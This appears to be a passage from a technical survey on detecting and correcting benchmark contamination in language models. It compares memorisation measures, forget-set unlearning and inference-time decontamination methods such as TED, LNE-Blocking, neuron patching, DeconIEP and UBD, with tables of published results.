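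A third option is to use a different benchmark for the same skill, but the results are harder to interpret. The score of Microsoft's small model Phi-2 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K appeared to be inflated by 39 points. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this was because the format of the reference benchmark did not allow written working. If the reference models are themselves contaminated, the method measures only how far a model's inflation exceeds theirs.

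Score comparisons can also catch translated leaks. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on a Spanish translation of MMLU's test questions, and its accuracy on the English original rose from 63.8% to 80.6%. The model's score on a memorisation test, which measures how much of a question's answer options the model can reproduce, rose from 10% to 73% after a leak in English but fell to 2% after the Spanish one.

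Yao and colleagues exposed such leaks by replacing each question's wrong options with correct answers to other questions. This makes the test easier for a model that understands the questions, because many of the new options are obviously irrelevant. A contaminated model has learned all of them as correct answers, so its score rises less or falls. Like ConStat, this method detects an inflated score without identifying the leaked questions. Disagreement between copies of a model, which a later section covers, is another sign of contamination.

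### Estimating how strongly a model has memorised a passage

Many passages in the training data leave little trace in the model, so anyone removing memorised text needs to know how likely the model is to reproduce each passage. To measure this, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, split a 100-token passage in half and calculate p, the probability that the model would produce exactly the second half when given the first. The evaluator already has the text, so the model does not need to generate anything. A single pass through the model gives the probability of each of the 50 tokens in the second half, and p is the product of these probabilities. The calculation assumes that the model samples from the 40 most probable tokens at each step.

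Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if p is at least 0.001, or one success in a thousand attempts. This standard is demanding because the 50 tokens need a geometric mean probability of about 87%. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a p of 0.143, so it would reproduce the text about once in seven attempts. Greedy decoding would have missed this passage because the model's most probable continuation differed slightly from the original.

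The exact probability still underestimates the risk, since a continuation that differs from the original by only a comma is also a copy. Cooper and colleagues therefore add the probabilities of all continuations within five token edits of the original. These are too many to list, so their algorithm keeps only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, which gives a lower bound on the total. For the *Gatsby* passage, the bound is 0.716, five times the exact probability.

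They applied these measures to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. Greedy decoding reproduced 0.61% exactly, while 1.42% were extractable based on the probability of an exact copy, and 2.57% when near-copies also counted. The rates were close to zero for 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after the training cutoff, which suggests that predictable prose alone does not explain the results. A developer could use p to decide which passages most need removal, though its value applies only to the chosen opening and sampling rule.

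### Why dropping the leaked questions is not enough

An evaluator with a membership test might simply delete every question it flags and score the model on the rest. Chai and colleagues derive what happens to the score. Let α be the fraction of questions that leaked, m the detector's miss rate, f its false-alarm rate, and A and B the model's accuracy on clean and leaked questions. Then

score after filtering = [(1 − α)(1 − f)A + αmB] ÷ [(1 − α)(1 − f) + αm].

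Suppose half of a 1,000-question benchmark leaked, and the model correctly answers 50% of the clean questions and 90% of the leaked ones. Both detectors in the table wrongly flag 10% of the clean questions.

| | Clean questions left | Leaked questions left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 500 | 500 | 70.0% |
| Detector that misses 14% | 450 | 70 | 55.4% |
| Detector that misses 73% | 450 | 365 | 67.9% |

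The 14% miss rate is roughly what Chai and colleagues measured for Min-K% on a model they had contaminated with MMLU. An AUC of 0.68 implies the 73% miss rate, again assuming bell curves of equal width, and a filter that weak removes only about 2 of the 20 points of inflation. Even the detector with the 14% miss rate fails when most of the benchmark has leaked, leaving a score of 73% at α = 0.9.

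Filtering also changes the benchmark. The formula assumes that the remaining clean questions are typical, but a detector based on low loss probably flags easier clean questions more often, which would lower the score. The filtered score can't be compared with published results on the full benchmark, or between models if each model's filter removes different questions.

### How the choice of forget set changes the outcome

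A request to stop a model from reproducing a song does not list the training documents that contain it. Jha and colleagues tested four ways of turning such a request into a forget set. For each model, they chose 50 songs and books that it could reproduce. Two forget sets came from keyword searches of different training corpora, and one came from a search for exact matches. The fourth used the text of the works, cut into the same short windows that the evaluation tested.

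They then ran three removal methods on each forget set. SimNPO lowers the probability of the forget set. UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after reducing the logit of the unwanted token. RMU disrupts the model's internal representation of the text. The first figure in the table is the percentage fall in the number of extractable windows from the 50 target works. The second is the fall for other works, which should have stayed near zero. All figures are averages over three models.

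| Source of forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, pretraining data | 10.5 / 18.7 | 98.2 / 83.5 | 32.8 / 35.5 |
| Keyword search, later training data | 6.8 / 20.1 | 92.9 / 86.5 | 37.4 / 48.2 |
| Exact-match search, later training data | 7.9 / 20.6 | 84.5 / 79.0 | 34.8 / 44.3 |
| The works' own text | 100.0 / 84.9 | 100.0 / 84.1 | 67.5 / 66.1 |

SimNPO achieved complete suppression with the works' own text but nearly failed with the searched sets. UNDIAL worked almost as well with the searched sets as with the works' own text. The choice of forget set also affected general ability. RMU lowered scores on a set of standard tests by between 12.7 and 20.5 points with the searched sets, but by 5.9 points with the works' own text. A removal method that does well with one forget set may therefore do badly with another.

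No combination was selective. Whenever the target works became hard to extract, most of the other works did too, perhaps because they share phrases. The forget sets differed in size, and larger ones led to more training steps, so some of the differences in results may reflect the amount of training. The fourth set also had an advantage because it contained the test windows themselves.

### When only some of the bad data has been found

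Suppose 1,000 test questions leaked into the training data and an auditor has found 200 of them. A model retrained without those 200 would still train on the other 800, so its score would still be inflated. The right reference is therefore a model trained without any of the 1,000 questions, rather than the usual one retrained without only the identified items. Nobody can train that model until they find the other 800. Corrective unlearning is the task of approximating it from a partial list of the leaked questions.

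*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods deteriorate quickly when less than 80% of the corrupted data is identified. The paper's method, RELOAD, takes one training step that moves the model away from the identified items, resets the weights most closely tied to them, and fine-tunes the model on the remaining data. The researchers tested it on an image classifier whose training data included 100 poisoned pictures, of the kind an attacker would add to cause errors. RELOAD restored high accuracy on the affected pictures even when only 10 of the 100 had been identified. In a similar test with more image categories, a slower method did better.

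Newatia and colleagues ran their corrective tests only on image classifiers, and the results may not carry over to language models. Poisoned images often share a pattern, so removing the effect of a few can weaken the effect of the rest. Two people's telephone numbers share no such pattern, so finding one does not help to remove the other. Leaked test questions probably fall in between, depending on how much the questions in a benchmark have in common.

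## Correcting answers to leaked test questions without changing the model

An evaluator who cannot tell which questions leaked can apply a correction to the whole benchmark. Ideally, the correction lowers accuracy on the leaked questions to what it would have been without the leak and has no effect on the others. The table lists six such output corrections.

| Method | What it changes | What the evaluator needs |
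|---|---|---|
| ITD (2024) | The wording of the question | Token probabilities, and a second model to rewrite questions |
| TED (2024) | Which sampled answers count | Text answers only |
| LNE-Blocking (2025) | The first few tokens of the answer | Token probabilities and control over decoding |
| Shortcut-neuron patching (2025) | About 5,000 internal signals | Weights, and a base model as reference |
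| Attention bypassing (2025) | The flow of information between tokens | Weights |
| DeconIEP (2026) | The vectors that represent the question | Weights, and a reference model during preparation |

### Rewriting the question

Inference-time decontamination (ITD) rewords suspicious questions so that a memorised answer is less likely to come up. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Decontamination*, proposed this procedure:

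1. Run the Min-K% membership test on every question and flag those that look like training data.
2. Have GPT-4 rewrite the flagged questions. A GSM8K problem gets a new setting but keeps its numbers and calculations, so eggs may become sweets. An MMLU question gets synonyms but keeps its names and numbers.
3. Run the test again and rewrite any question that is still flagged, up to three times in total.
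4. Score the model on the mixture of original and rewritten questions.

To test ITD, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on half of each benchmark's test questions. The MMLU figures for leaked questions come from a sample of 850.

| Accuracy of the contaminated model | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions, original wording | 40.1% | 87.5% |
| Leaked questions, flagged ones rewritten | 30.9% | 70.9% |
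| Leaked questions, all rewritten | 28.8% | 61.3% |
| Unleaked questions | 18.6% | 53.6% |

Rewriting the flagged questions closed 43% of the gap between leaked and unleaked questions on GSM8K and 49% on MMLU. Some of the gap remained because the detector missed 37% of the leaked GSM8K questions and 21% of the leaked MMLU questions. Even rewriting every question left gaps of 10 points on GSM8K and 8 on MMLU.

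A rewrite can also lower a score by making the question harder. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues checked this by giving the rewritten questions to the original Llama 2. Its accuracy went from 12.6% to 13.3% on GSM8K and from 45.7% to 44.0% on MMLU, so average difficulty hardly changed. Individual questions can still change even when the average is stable, and the fidelity measure described earlier would detect this. Human reviewers found that 3.9% of the GSM8K rewrites had a different answer, despite the instruction to keep the numbers.

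Later tests were less favourable. When Chai and colleagues applied ITD to a Mistral model that had trained on each leaked TruthfulQA question three times, accuracy stayed at 97.6%. Sun, Zhan and Gales paraphrased every question in half of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and averaged the results of three paraphrases. For a small Llama model, this reduced residual contamination (RC) only from 17.2 points to 14.7. These results fit the earlier finding that training on paraphrases inflates scores about as much as training on exact copies. A model that can apply an answer learned from a paraphrase to the original question can probably do the reverse. Neither test used the more drastic GSM8K rewriting, which changes the whole setting of a problem.

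### Discarding answers that look memorised

A model that has memorised an answer tends to produce nearly the same text every time. TED, short for "trustworthy evaluation via output distribution", uses this tendency to filter the model's answers. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, describe the steps:

1. Generate one answer by greedy decoding. This is the text that the model is most likely to have memorised.
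2. Sample 50 more answers at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how random the sampling is.
3. Discard every sample that is within two token edits of the greedy answer.
4. Discard exact duplicates among the rest.
5. Take the share of the remaining answers that are correct as the model's score.

The method suits long answers such as programs. Two one-letter answers never differ by more than one token, so step 3 would discard every answer to a multiple-choice question unless the model also writes out its reasoning or the evaluator changes the threshold.

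Dong and colleagues trained models on leaked questions up to 20 times and compared the scores with and without TED.

| Times trained on the leaked questions | 0 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 21.9% | 25.7% | 55.3% | 84.6% | 93.0% |
| Score with TED | 20.9% | 24.1% | 36.4% | 32.1% | 30.8% |

TED lowered the clean model's score by only one point and removed most of the inflation after 20 exposures. Nearly all of the effect came from step 3. The worst result was after seven exposures, probably because many memorised answers still differed from the greedy answer by more than two tokens and so passed the filter.

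TED also lowered the score of a November 2023 version of ChatGPT on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from 72.5% to 59.6%. The model's score on competition problems published after its training data ended hardly changed from 7.9%. This suggests that HumanEval had leaked into the model's training data, but the competition score may also have hardly changed because there were few correct answers for TED to discard.

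Heavy contamination can make TED overcorrect. Suppose a model gives the memorised correct answer in 48 of 50 samples. TED discards those 48 and scores the model on the other two, which are likely to be wrong. Chai and colleagues observed this with Mistral on TruthfulQA, where the clean model's accuracy was 28.7%. After one, three and five repeats of the leaked questions, TED gave scores of 78.5%, 53.5% and 8.6%, going from far too high to far too low. With LLaMA-3, TED still gave 86.6% after five repeats, compared with 47.4% for the clean model. An evaluator who does not know how strongly a model has memorised the questions cannot tell whether the TED score is too high or too low.

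### Blocking the most probable tokens

Sampling works poorly on a heavily contaminated model because it rarely produces anything except the memorised answer. LNE-Blocking, which Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LNE-Blocking*, forces the model to depart from that answer. It first estimates how strongly the model has memorised the answer, using length-normalised entropy (LNE). Entropy measures the uncertainty of a probability distribution and is zero when one token has all the probability. If pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i of an answer with N tokens,

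LNE = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Generate an answer by greedy decoding and compute its LNE. A low value suggests memorisation.
2. Calculate the number of tokens to block, n = round[T × (1 − LNE/2)], where T is the maximum for the task.
3. Generate the answer again. At each of the first n positions, exclude the most probable token and use the second most probable. Continue with ordinary greedy decoding.

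Hou and colleagues set T to 4 for HumanEval and 7 for GSM8K. With T = 4, the method blocks four tokens for an answer with an LNE of 0.2 and two for an answer with an LNE of 1.2. It blocks at least one token for any LNE below 1.75, so it also interferes with many answers that the model did not memorise.

The LNE-Blocking paper compares its method with TED on models trained on the test questions for 20 rounds. The table gives average scores over the first third of the rounds (mild contamination) and the last third (heavy contamination). Each method has its own target score because TED samples its answers and LNE-Blocking uses greedy decoding.

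| | Clean, sampled | TED, mild | TED, heavy | Clean, greedy | Blocking, mild | Blocking, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 6B, HumanEval | 12.2% | 14.8% | 21.1% | 16.5% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 39.7% | 17.6% | 34.8% | 35.6% | 30.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 22.1% | 34.8% | 11.3% | 14.5% | 16.3% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 71.9% | 72.3% | 5.0% | 55.5% | 42.9% | 48.8% |

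LNE-Blocking came closer to its target than TED in all four cases of heavy contamination. TED failed on the heavily contaminated Llama 3.1, giving it a score of 5.0% on GSM8K when the clean model scores 71.9%. But TED came closer in two of the mild cases, and in one of them, Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, it almost matched its target.

Blocking can lower a score without removing any memorised content. It reduced the clean Llama 3.1's score on GSM8K from 55.5% to 47.5%, and the clean CodeGen's score on HumanEval from 16.5% to 7.3%. It also broke some of the code. After blocking, 39.6% of the heavily contaminated model's programs had syntax or indentation errors, compared with 8.5% of the clean Llama 3.1's programs before blocking. A corrected score can therefore be close to the target partly because broken programs offset the remaining inflation.

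One HumanEval problem is to find the deepest level of nesting in a string of parentheses. A contaminated model solved it from memory, but with the memorised answer blocked, it wrote a program that only counted the opening parentheses. Hou and colleagues interpret this wrong answer as the model's genuine ability, but it could equally be the result of forcing the program to begin with unlikely tokens. The same doubt applies to Microsoft's small coding model Phi-1, whose HumanEval score fell from 52.4% to 27.4% under this method, although nobody had deliberately contaminated it. Hou and colleagues suggest that Phi-1 may be overfitted, but the fall is weak evidence of this because the method also halved the score of the clean CodeGen model.

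### Replacing internal signals

An evaluator with access to the weights can intervene inside the model. Each of its layers contains thousands of neurons, which are intermediate values that the layer computes for every token. Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, argue that contamination creates shortcuts to the answer and that a small share of neurons carries them. Their method finds these neurons and replaces their values with those of the base model:

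1. Fine-tune one copy of the base model on data that includes benchmark questions and another on data without them.
2. Run both copies on the leaked questions. For each neuron, compute the root mean square difference between its two values at the last token of the question.
3. Test neurons in groups of 512. Replace the group's values with those of the base model while each copy generates its answers, and record how accuracy changes.
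4. Rank the neurons by these results and keep the top 5,000, which is 1.4% of the neurons in Llama 2 7B.
5. To evaluate a suspect model, run the base model alongside it and copy over the values of the selected neurons at every token.

If a is the accuracy of a copy before step 3 and a′ its accuracy with the group replaced, the group's causal score is

C = (a − a′ for the contaminated copy) + 1 − (a − a′ for the uncontaminated copy).

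For example, a group of neurons that lowers the contaminated copy's accuracy from 80% to 50% and the uncontaminated copy's from 20% to 19% scores 0.30 + 1 − 0.01 = 1.29. A group that lowers both by the same number of points scores only 1 and probably supports general ability. The search took 78 hours on three A100 graphics processors for each model architecture. The neurons differ greatly between architectures, so each new one needs its own search.

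Zhu, Tu and colleagues leaked half of the GSM8K test questions to several copies of Llama 2 7B. The base model scored 18.5% on those questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 20.2% | 21.5% |
| Test questions, once | 40.5% | 27.0% |
| Test questions, five times | 80.0% | 30.2% |
| Paraphrased test questions, five times | 46.5% | 26.8% |
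| GSM8K's official training questions | 35.0% | 28.5% |

Patching removed most of the score inflation and had little effect on the model trained only on general instructions. Patching the neurons found with GSM8K also worked on another mathematics benchmark, MAWPS, where it lowered a contaminated model's score from 83.2% to 38.5%. A model without the leak scored 32.0% on MAWPS.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. The only GSM8K questions used to train that model were those published for training, and Zhu, Tu and colleagues attribute its extra points to familiarity with the format. But on a different mathematics dataset it scored 24.6%, against 21.0% for the model trained on general instructions, so some of the gain was probably real skill. Patching makes the suspect model behave more like the base model, so it may remove legitimate improvements along with the shortcut.

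In tests by Chai and colleagues, patching often overcorrected. After three repeats, it lowered Qwen2.5's score on exactly leaked MMLU questions from 90.5% to 41.6%. The clean model scored 67.0%, so patching left the score further from the clean result than the leak had.

Attention is the step in each layer that combines information from different tokens. Attention bypassing replaces it with a step that passes each token's information forward unmixed, and requires neither a reference model nor a search for neurons. Chai and colleagues took the idea from Menta and colleagues, who had found that bypassing attention in the deeper layers makes models reproduce much less memorised text.

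The effect on benchmark scores depended heavily on the model. LLaMA-3's accuracy on leaked TruthfulQA questions fell to about 59%, 12 points above the clean model, whether the questions had appeared once, three or five times. Mistral's accuracy stayed at 93.3% after three repeats. On unseen MMLU questions, bypassing raised the contaminated LLaMA-3's score from 66.9% to 70.7%, further above the clean model's 54.9%.

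### Adding a small perturbation to the question

DeconIEP, the method that Chai and colleagues propose, leaves both the text and the model's internal layers unchanged. Before a model processes a question, it converts each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. DeconIEP adds a small amount to every number. A separate network, the generator, computes these amounts for each question:

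δ(x) = ζ × tanh(G(e(x))).

Here e(x) is the embedding of question x, G is the generator, and ζ is the perturbation budget, set to 0.001. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no number in the embedding can change by more than ζ. The generator is a four-layer transformer, far smaller than the model under test.

It learns which perturbations to use from a reference model, normally the base model from which the suspect was fine-tuned:

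1. Take 400 auxiliary questions from the same benchmark that are not among those used for scoring.
2. Give each question to the reference model and record its output distribution, p_ref. Draw answer tokens, y_ref, from that distribution.
3. Give the question with its perturbation to the contaminated model and record its distribution, p_con.
4. Adjust the generator, but neither of the models, to reduce the loss.
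5. After training, use the generator to perturb each test question once and score the contaminated model's answers as usual.

The loss combines KL divergence and cross-entropy:

L = λ₁ × KL(p_con ‖ p_ref) + λ₂ × CE(p_con, y_ref).

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two terms. The second term is the ordinary training loss, computed on the reference's sampled answer instead of real text, and it keeps training stable. The generator never needs the correct answers.

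Random noise of the same size was much less reliable than the learned perturbations and became unstable at larger budgets, so the direction of the perturbation matters as well as its size. Most of the benefit of the auxiliary questions came from the first 100. Reserving 400 questions, however, leaves only about half of TruthfulQA's 817 for scoring.

Because the changes are small, the perturbed embeddings stay closer to the originals than the embeddings of paraphrased questions do, but this does not guarantee that the questions stay equally difficult. The loss also rewards agreement with the reference regardless of why the model disagreed with it, so DeconIEP, like neuron patching, could suppress skills that the model gained legitimately through fine-tuning.

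### Results on the same contaminated models

In January 2026 Chai and colleagues compared DeconIEP with four of the other methods on Mistral, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3. They contaminated the models with questions from TruthfulQA or MMLU, repeating each question once, three times or five times. The table gives RC, as a fraction, for exact copies repeated three times.

| | TruthfulQA: Mistral | Qwen2.5 | LLaMA-3 | MMLU: Mistral | Qwen2.5 | LLaMA-3 |
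|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.689 | 0.421 | 0.512 | 0.441 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| ITD | 0.689 | 0.421 | 0.469 | 0.435 | 0.228 | 0.310 |
| TED | 0.248 | 0.325 | 0.493 | 0.227 | 0.167 | 0.288 |
| Neuron patching | 0.381 | 0.129 | 0.345 | 0.071 | 0.254 | 0.114 |
| Attention bypassing | 0.646 | 0.095 | 0.120 | 0.382 | 0.137 | 0.125 |
| DeconIEP | 0.246 | 0.065 | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.115 | 0.165 |

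DeconIEP had the lowest RC in five of the six columns. The exception was LLaMA-3 on MMLU, where neuron patching and attention bypassing both did better. On Mistral with TruthfulQA, DeconIEP's lead over TED was negligible, and its corrected accuracy of 53.3% was still almost twice the clean model's 28.7%.

DeconIEP's advantage depended on how often the questions had leaked. The next table compares it with the other method that had the lowest RC in each case.

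| Exact copies | Once: DeconIEP / best rival | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 0.079 / 0.343 (patching) | 0.246 / 0.248 (TED) | 0.308 / 0.201 (TED) |
| Qwen2.5, TruthfulQA | 0.063 / 0.047 (bypassing) | 0.065 / 0.095 (bypassing) | 0.235 / 0.038 (patching) |
| LLaMA-3, TruthfulQA | 0.043 / 0.115 (bypassing) | 0.062 / 0.120 (bypassing) | 0.187 / 0.115 (bypassing) |
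| Mistral, MMLU | 0.027 / 0.047 (TED) | 0.007 / 0.071 (patching) | 0.003 / 0.057 (patching) |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU | 0.035 / 0.051 (bypassing) | 0.115 / 0.137 (bypassing) | 0.135 / 0.080 (bypassing) |
| LLaMA-3, MMLU | 0.040 / 0.029 (patching) | 0.165 / 0.114 (patching) | 0.160 / 0.121 (bypassing) |

After five repeats, at least one other method beat DeconIEP in five of the six cases. A perturbation limited to 0.001 may be too weak to overcome such strong memorisation. But none of the other methods was consistently reliable. Neuron patching was almost exact for Qwen2.5 on TruthfulQA, but its RC for the same model on MMLU was 0.265. TED's win on Mistral came from the overcorrection described above, which put the score 20 points below the clean model's. Without a clean model for comparison, an evaluator would not know which of these alternatives to choose.

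The results for paraphrased leaks were similar. After three repeats, DeconIEP reduced LLaMA-3's RC on TruthfulQA from 0.514 to 0.053, the best result for that model. Neuron patching did better for Qwen2.5, with an RC of 0.005 compared with DeconIEP's 0.101. In a smaller test on HumanEval with LLaMA-3, TED reduced the RC after five repeats from 0.36 to 0.20, and DeconIEP reduced it to 0.08.

Sun, Zhan and Gales tested DeconIEP against their own method, and DeconIEP again brought accuracy close to the target. A small Llama model contaminated with half of MMLU-Pro scored 60.6% on the leaked questions. DeconIEP lowered this to 42.7%, compared with 43.4% for their uncontaminated model. For a small Qwen model, it reduced RC from 24.6 points to 5.0.

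The individual answers improved much less. For the Llama model, mean KL divergence from the uncontaminated model fell from 0.84 to 0.62. The mean difference in the probability of the correct answer fell only from 0.23 to 0.22. The corrected model therefore had nearly the right total but often the wrong probabilities on particular questions. DeconIEP also lowered accuracy on unleaked questions from the same benchmark, which a later section covers.

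### Choosing the strength without a clean score

Each of these methods has at least one setting that controls how much it lowers the score, and researchers chose most of these settings using models whose clean score they knew. For programming tasks, TED discards answers within two token edits of the greedy one. When Hou and colleagues applied it to arithmetic, they searched for a suitable threshold and chose 50. They chose LNE-Blocking's limits of 4 and 7 tokens by testing Llama 2, and used 30 for summarising scientific papers. Zhu, Tu and colleagues chose to replace 5,000 neurons because at that number the contaminated model's accuracy had fallen to about that of the uncontaminated one. Replacing more than 20,000 damaged both models.

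DeconIEP's budget has an equally large effect. For LLaMA-3 on MMLU after three repeats, raising the budget, ζ, from 0.001 to 0.003 reduces RC from 0.165 to 0.034, which is better than any other method, but it also lowers accuracy on clean data more. An evaluator who raises the budget until the score looks plausible is only reproducing a prior guess about the model's ability. A sounder approach is to contaminate a copy of the base model, tune the method on that copy, and then apply it to the suspect model. The right setting still depends on how often the questions leaked, which the evaluator usually does not know.

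The methods that use a reference model also depend on how clean it is. DeconIEP tolerated a mildly contaminated reference, but Chai and colleagues warn that it may perform worse if the reference is heavily contaminated or behaves very differently from the suspect model. Zhu, Tu and colleagues assume that their base models are clean but acknowledge that they may not be. If a base model has memorised the benchmark, patching can copy the shortcut back into the model under test, and the corrected score will still be too high.

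## Estimating contamination from disagreement between copies of a model

A model memorises some leaked questions more than others, so a correction of fixed strength is too weak for some and too strong for others. Uncertainty-based decontamination (UBD), which Sun, Zhan and Gales proposed in June 2026, estimates a separate strength for each question. It compares several copies of the contaminated model, trained on the same data in different orders, and treats disagreement about the right answer as a sign of memorisation. UBD uses the estimate in both an output correction and a parameter update with soft targets.

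UBD needs the copies of the model and the benchmark's answer key, but not a clean reference model or a list of the leaked questions. It processes every question, leaked or not.

### Why copies might disagree about memorised questions

A contaminated model may give the right answer a probability of 90% either because the question is easy and many other training examples support the answer, or because the question is hard and the leak supplied the answer. A single model's output looks the same either way, but Sun, Zhan and Gales argue that comparing several copies trained in different orders can distinguish the two cases. If many examples support an answer, all the copies should end up confident in it. If only one example supports it, its effect depends on when it appeared and how much later training overwrote it, so some copies keep the answer and others partly lose it.

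Their evidence that timing matters comes from *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024), which studied Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints. It compared the change in the probability of a batch of text after the model trained on it with the change for held-out text over the same period. By the end of the first pass through the data, the models had forgotten many batches, and they remembered the last ones best. An earlier study of the same models had found that position in the training order made no difference, which Lesci and colleagues attribute to a different way of measuring memorisation. Their results are averages over batches, so they do not show directly that two copies would disagree about a particular question.

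In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of small models and measured how often a membership test correctly identified each training passage. For a model with 140 million parameters, this probability had an average standard deviation of 0.143. For many passages the probability was close to 50%, so the test result could change with the random seed that set the batch order.

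Evidence also suggests that copies agree on easy material. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that the predictions of differently seeded models converged faster and more reliably on frequent tokens than on rare ones.

The difficulty for UBD is that copies also disagree about hard questions that never leaked:

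- Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared Pythia models that differed only in their seed. As the models grew, disagreement shrank more slowly on difficult tokens than on easy ones.
- Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned an older language model, RoBERTa-large, with five seeds. On average, two copies gave the same answer to between 68% and 98% of held-out items, depending on the classification task.
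- Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, fine-tuned five copies of Mistral-7B on science and mathematics questions from MMLU. The copies disagreed more about held-out questions from those subjects than about questions from two datasets they had not trained on.

Earlier work interpreted the statistic that UBD uses differently. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) computed the standard deviation of the right answer's probability across the epochs of a single training run, and took a high value to mean that the model was indecisive about the item. Disagreement shows that an answer is unstable, but memorisation is only one possible cause.

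### Turning disagreement into a correction

Let pₘ be the probability that copy m gives to the right answer, and μ the average over all M copies. The standard deviation is

σ = √[(1/M) Σₘ (pₘ − μ)²].

UBD uses σ to estimate the correction factor α introduced earlier, the ratio of the right answer's clean probability to its contaminated one:

α̂ = 1 − 2σ if p ≥ T, and α̂ = 1 otherwise.

Here p is the right answer's probability in the copy under repair, and T is a threshold below which the method makes no correction. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5, so α̂ always lies between 0 and 1. The rescaling described earlier then gives:

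new probability of the right answer = α̂ × p,

new probability of another option = old probability × (1 − α̂ × p) ÷ (1 − p).

Suppose four copies assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 to the right answer. The mean is 0.65 and every copy is 0.25 away from it, so σ is 0.25 and α̂ is 0.5. If the last two copies assigned 0.2 instead, σ would be 0.35 and α̂ would be 0.3. The table shows the effect on one of the confident copies in each case.

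| Option | Before correction | Other copies at 0.4 | Other copies at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Wrong answer 1 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.438 |
| Wrong answer 2 | 0.03 | 0.165 | 0.219 |
| Wrong answer 3 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.073 |

In the first case, the right answer remains the most probable, so the copy's accuracy does not change even though its distribution does. In the second case, a wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one.

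Sun, Zhan and Gales chose the multiplier 2 to keep α̂ within its range and did not fit it to data. It gives exactly the right result in one special case, when half the copies have memorised the answer completely and give it a probability of 1, while the other half give it the clean probability c. Then σ is (1 − c)/2, so α̂ and the corrected probability both equal c. The estimate is less accurate when the split is uneven. With three copies at 0.9 and one at 0.4, a confident copy falls only to 0.51. With all four at 0.9, σ is zero and the method changes nothing.

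UBD therefore cannot correct the answer to a question that every copy has memorised equally well, however inflated that answer is. This may make it unsuitable for heavy contamination, because copies that answer almost every leaked question correctly can disagree very little. The contaminated models in the UBD experiments answered between 61% and 86% of the leaked questions correctly. Sun, Zhan and Gales did not test how the results change with the number of repeats.

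The threshold protects copies that have not memorised a question. In the first example, a threshold of 0 would also cut the right answer's probability from 0.4 to 0.2 in those copies, while a threshold of 0.5 leaves it at 0.4.

For the parameter update, the corrected distributions become soft targets. If p̂ᵢ(y) is the target probability of option y on question i, and P(y | xᵢ) is the model's current probability, training minimises the cross-entropy

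L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σ_y p̂ᵢ(y) ln P(y | xᵢ).

This loss is lowest when the model's output equals the target. Training pushes each logit in proportion to the difference between the current probability and the target. In the first example, it pushes the right answer's logit down with a strength of 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45, and the other three up with strengths of 0.27, 0.135 and 0.045. If the copies agree, the target is almost the same as the model's own output, so training changes the model little. The update needs the copies and the answer key only during training, whereas the output correction needs them for every question it corrects.

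### Results on leaked questions

Sun, Zhan and Gales tested UBD on the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, using MMLU-Pro and MATH-MCQA. They split each benchmark randomly into two halves and trained the contaminated models on one half and the reference models on the other. Both sets of models also trained on the same 110,000 or so general examples. They trained five copies of each model with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them. Each copy used a different seed, which changed both the starting values of these matrices and the order of the data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of order.

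On MMLU-Pro, the true factors could be calculated from the reference models and compared with the estimates. The correlation was above 0.8 for questions where the contaminated model gave the right answer a probability of at least 50%, and it passed 0.9 at higher thresholds. An estimate based on the log-probability of the right answer reached a correlation of barely more than 0.4. Disagreement between copies therefore carries information about memorisation that one copy's confidence does not, although a high correlation does not guarantee that the estimated factors are the right size.

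The next table gives Llama's results on MMLU-Pro. The last two columns give the distance from the reference model on the leaked half, using the per-question measures introduced earlier.

| | Accuracy, leaked half | Accuracy, unleaked half | Mean KL divergence | Mean probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 43.4% | – | 0 | 0 |
| Contaminated model | 60.6% | 42.2% | 0.84 | 0.23 |
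| Paraphrasing and shuffled options | 51.8% | 41.5% | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| UBD correction, T = 0 | 43.7% | 30.0% | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| UBD correction, T = 0.5 | 51.7% | 36.4% | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| UBD update, T = 0 | 52.1% | 33.3% | 0.52 | 0.17 |
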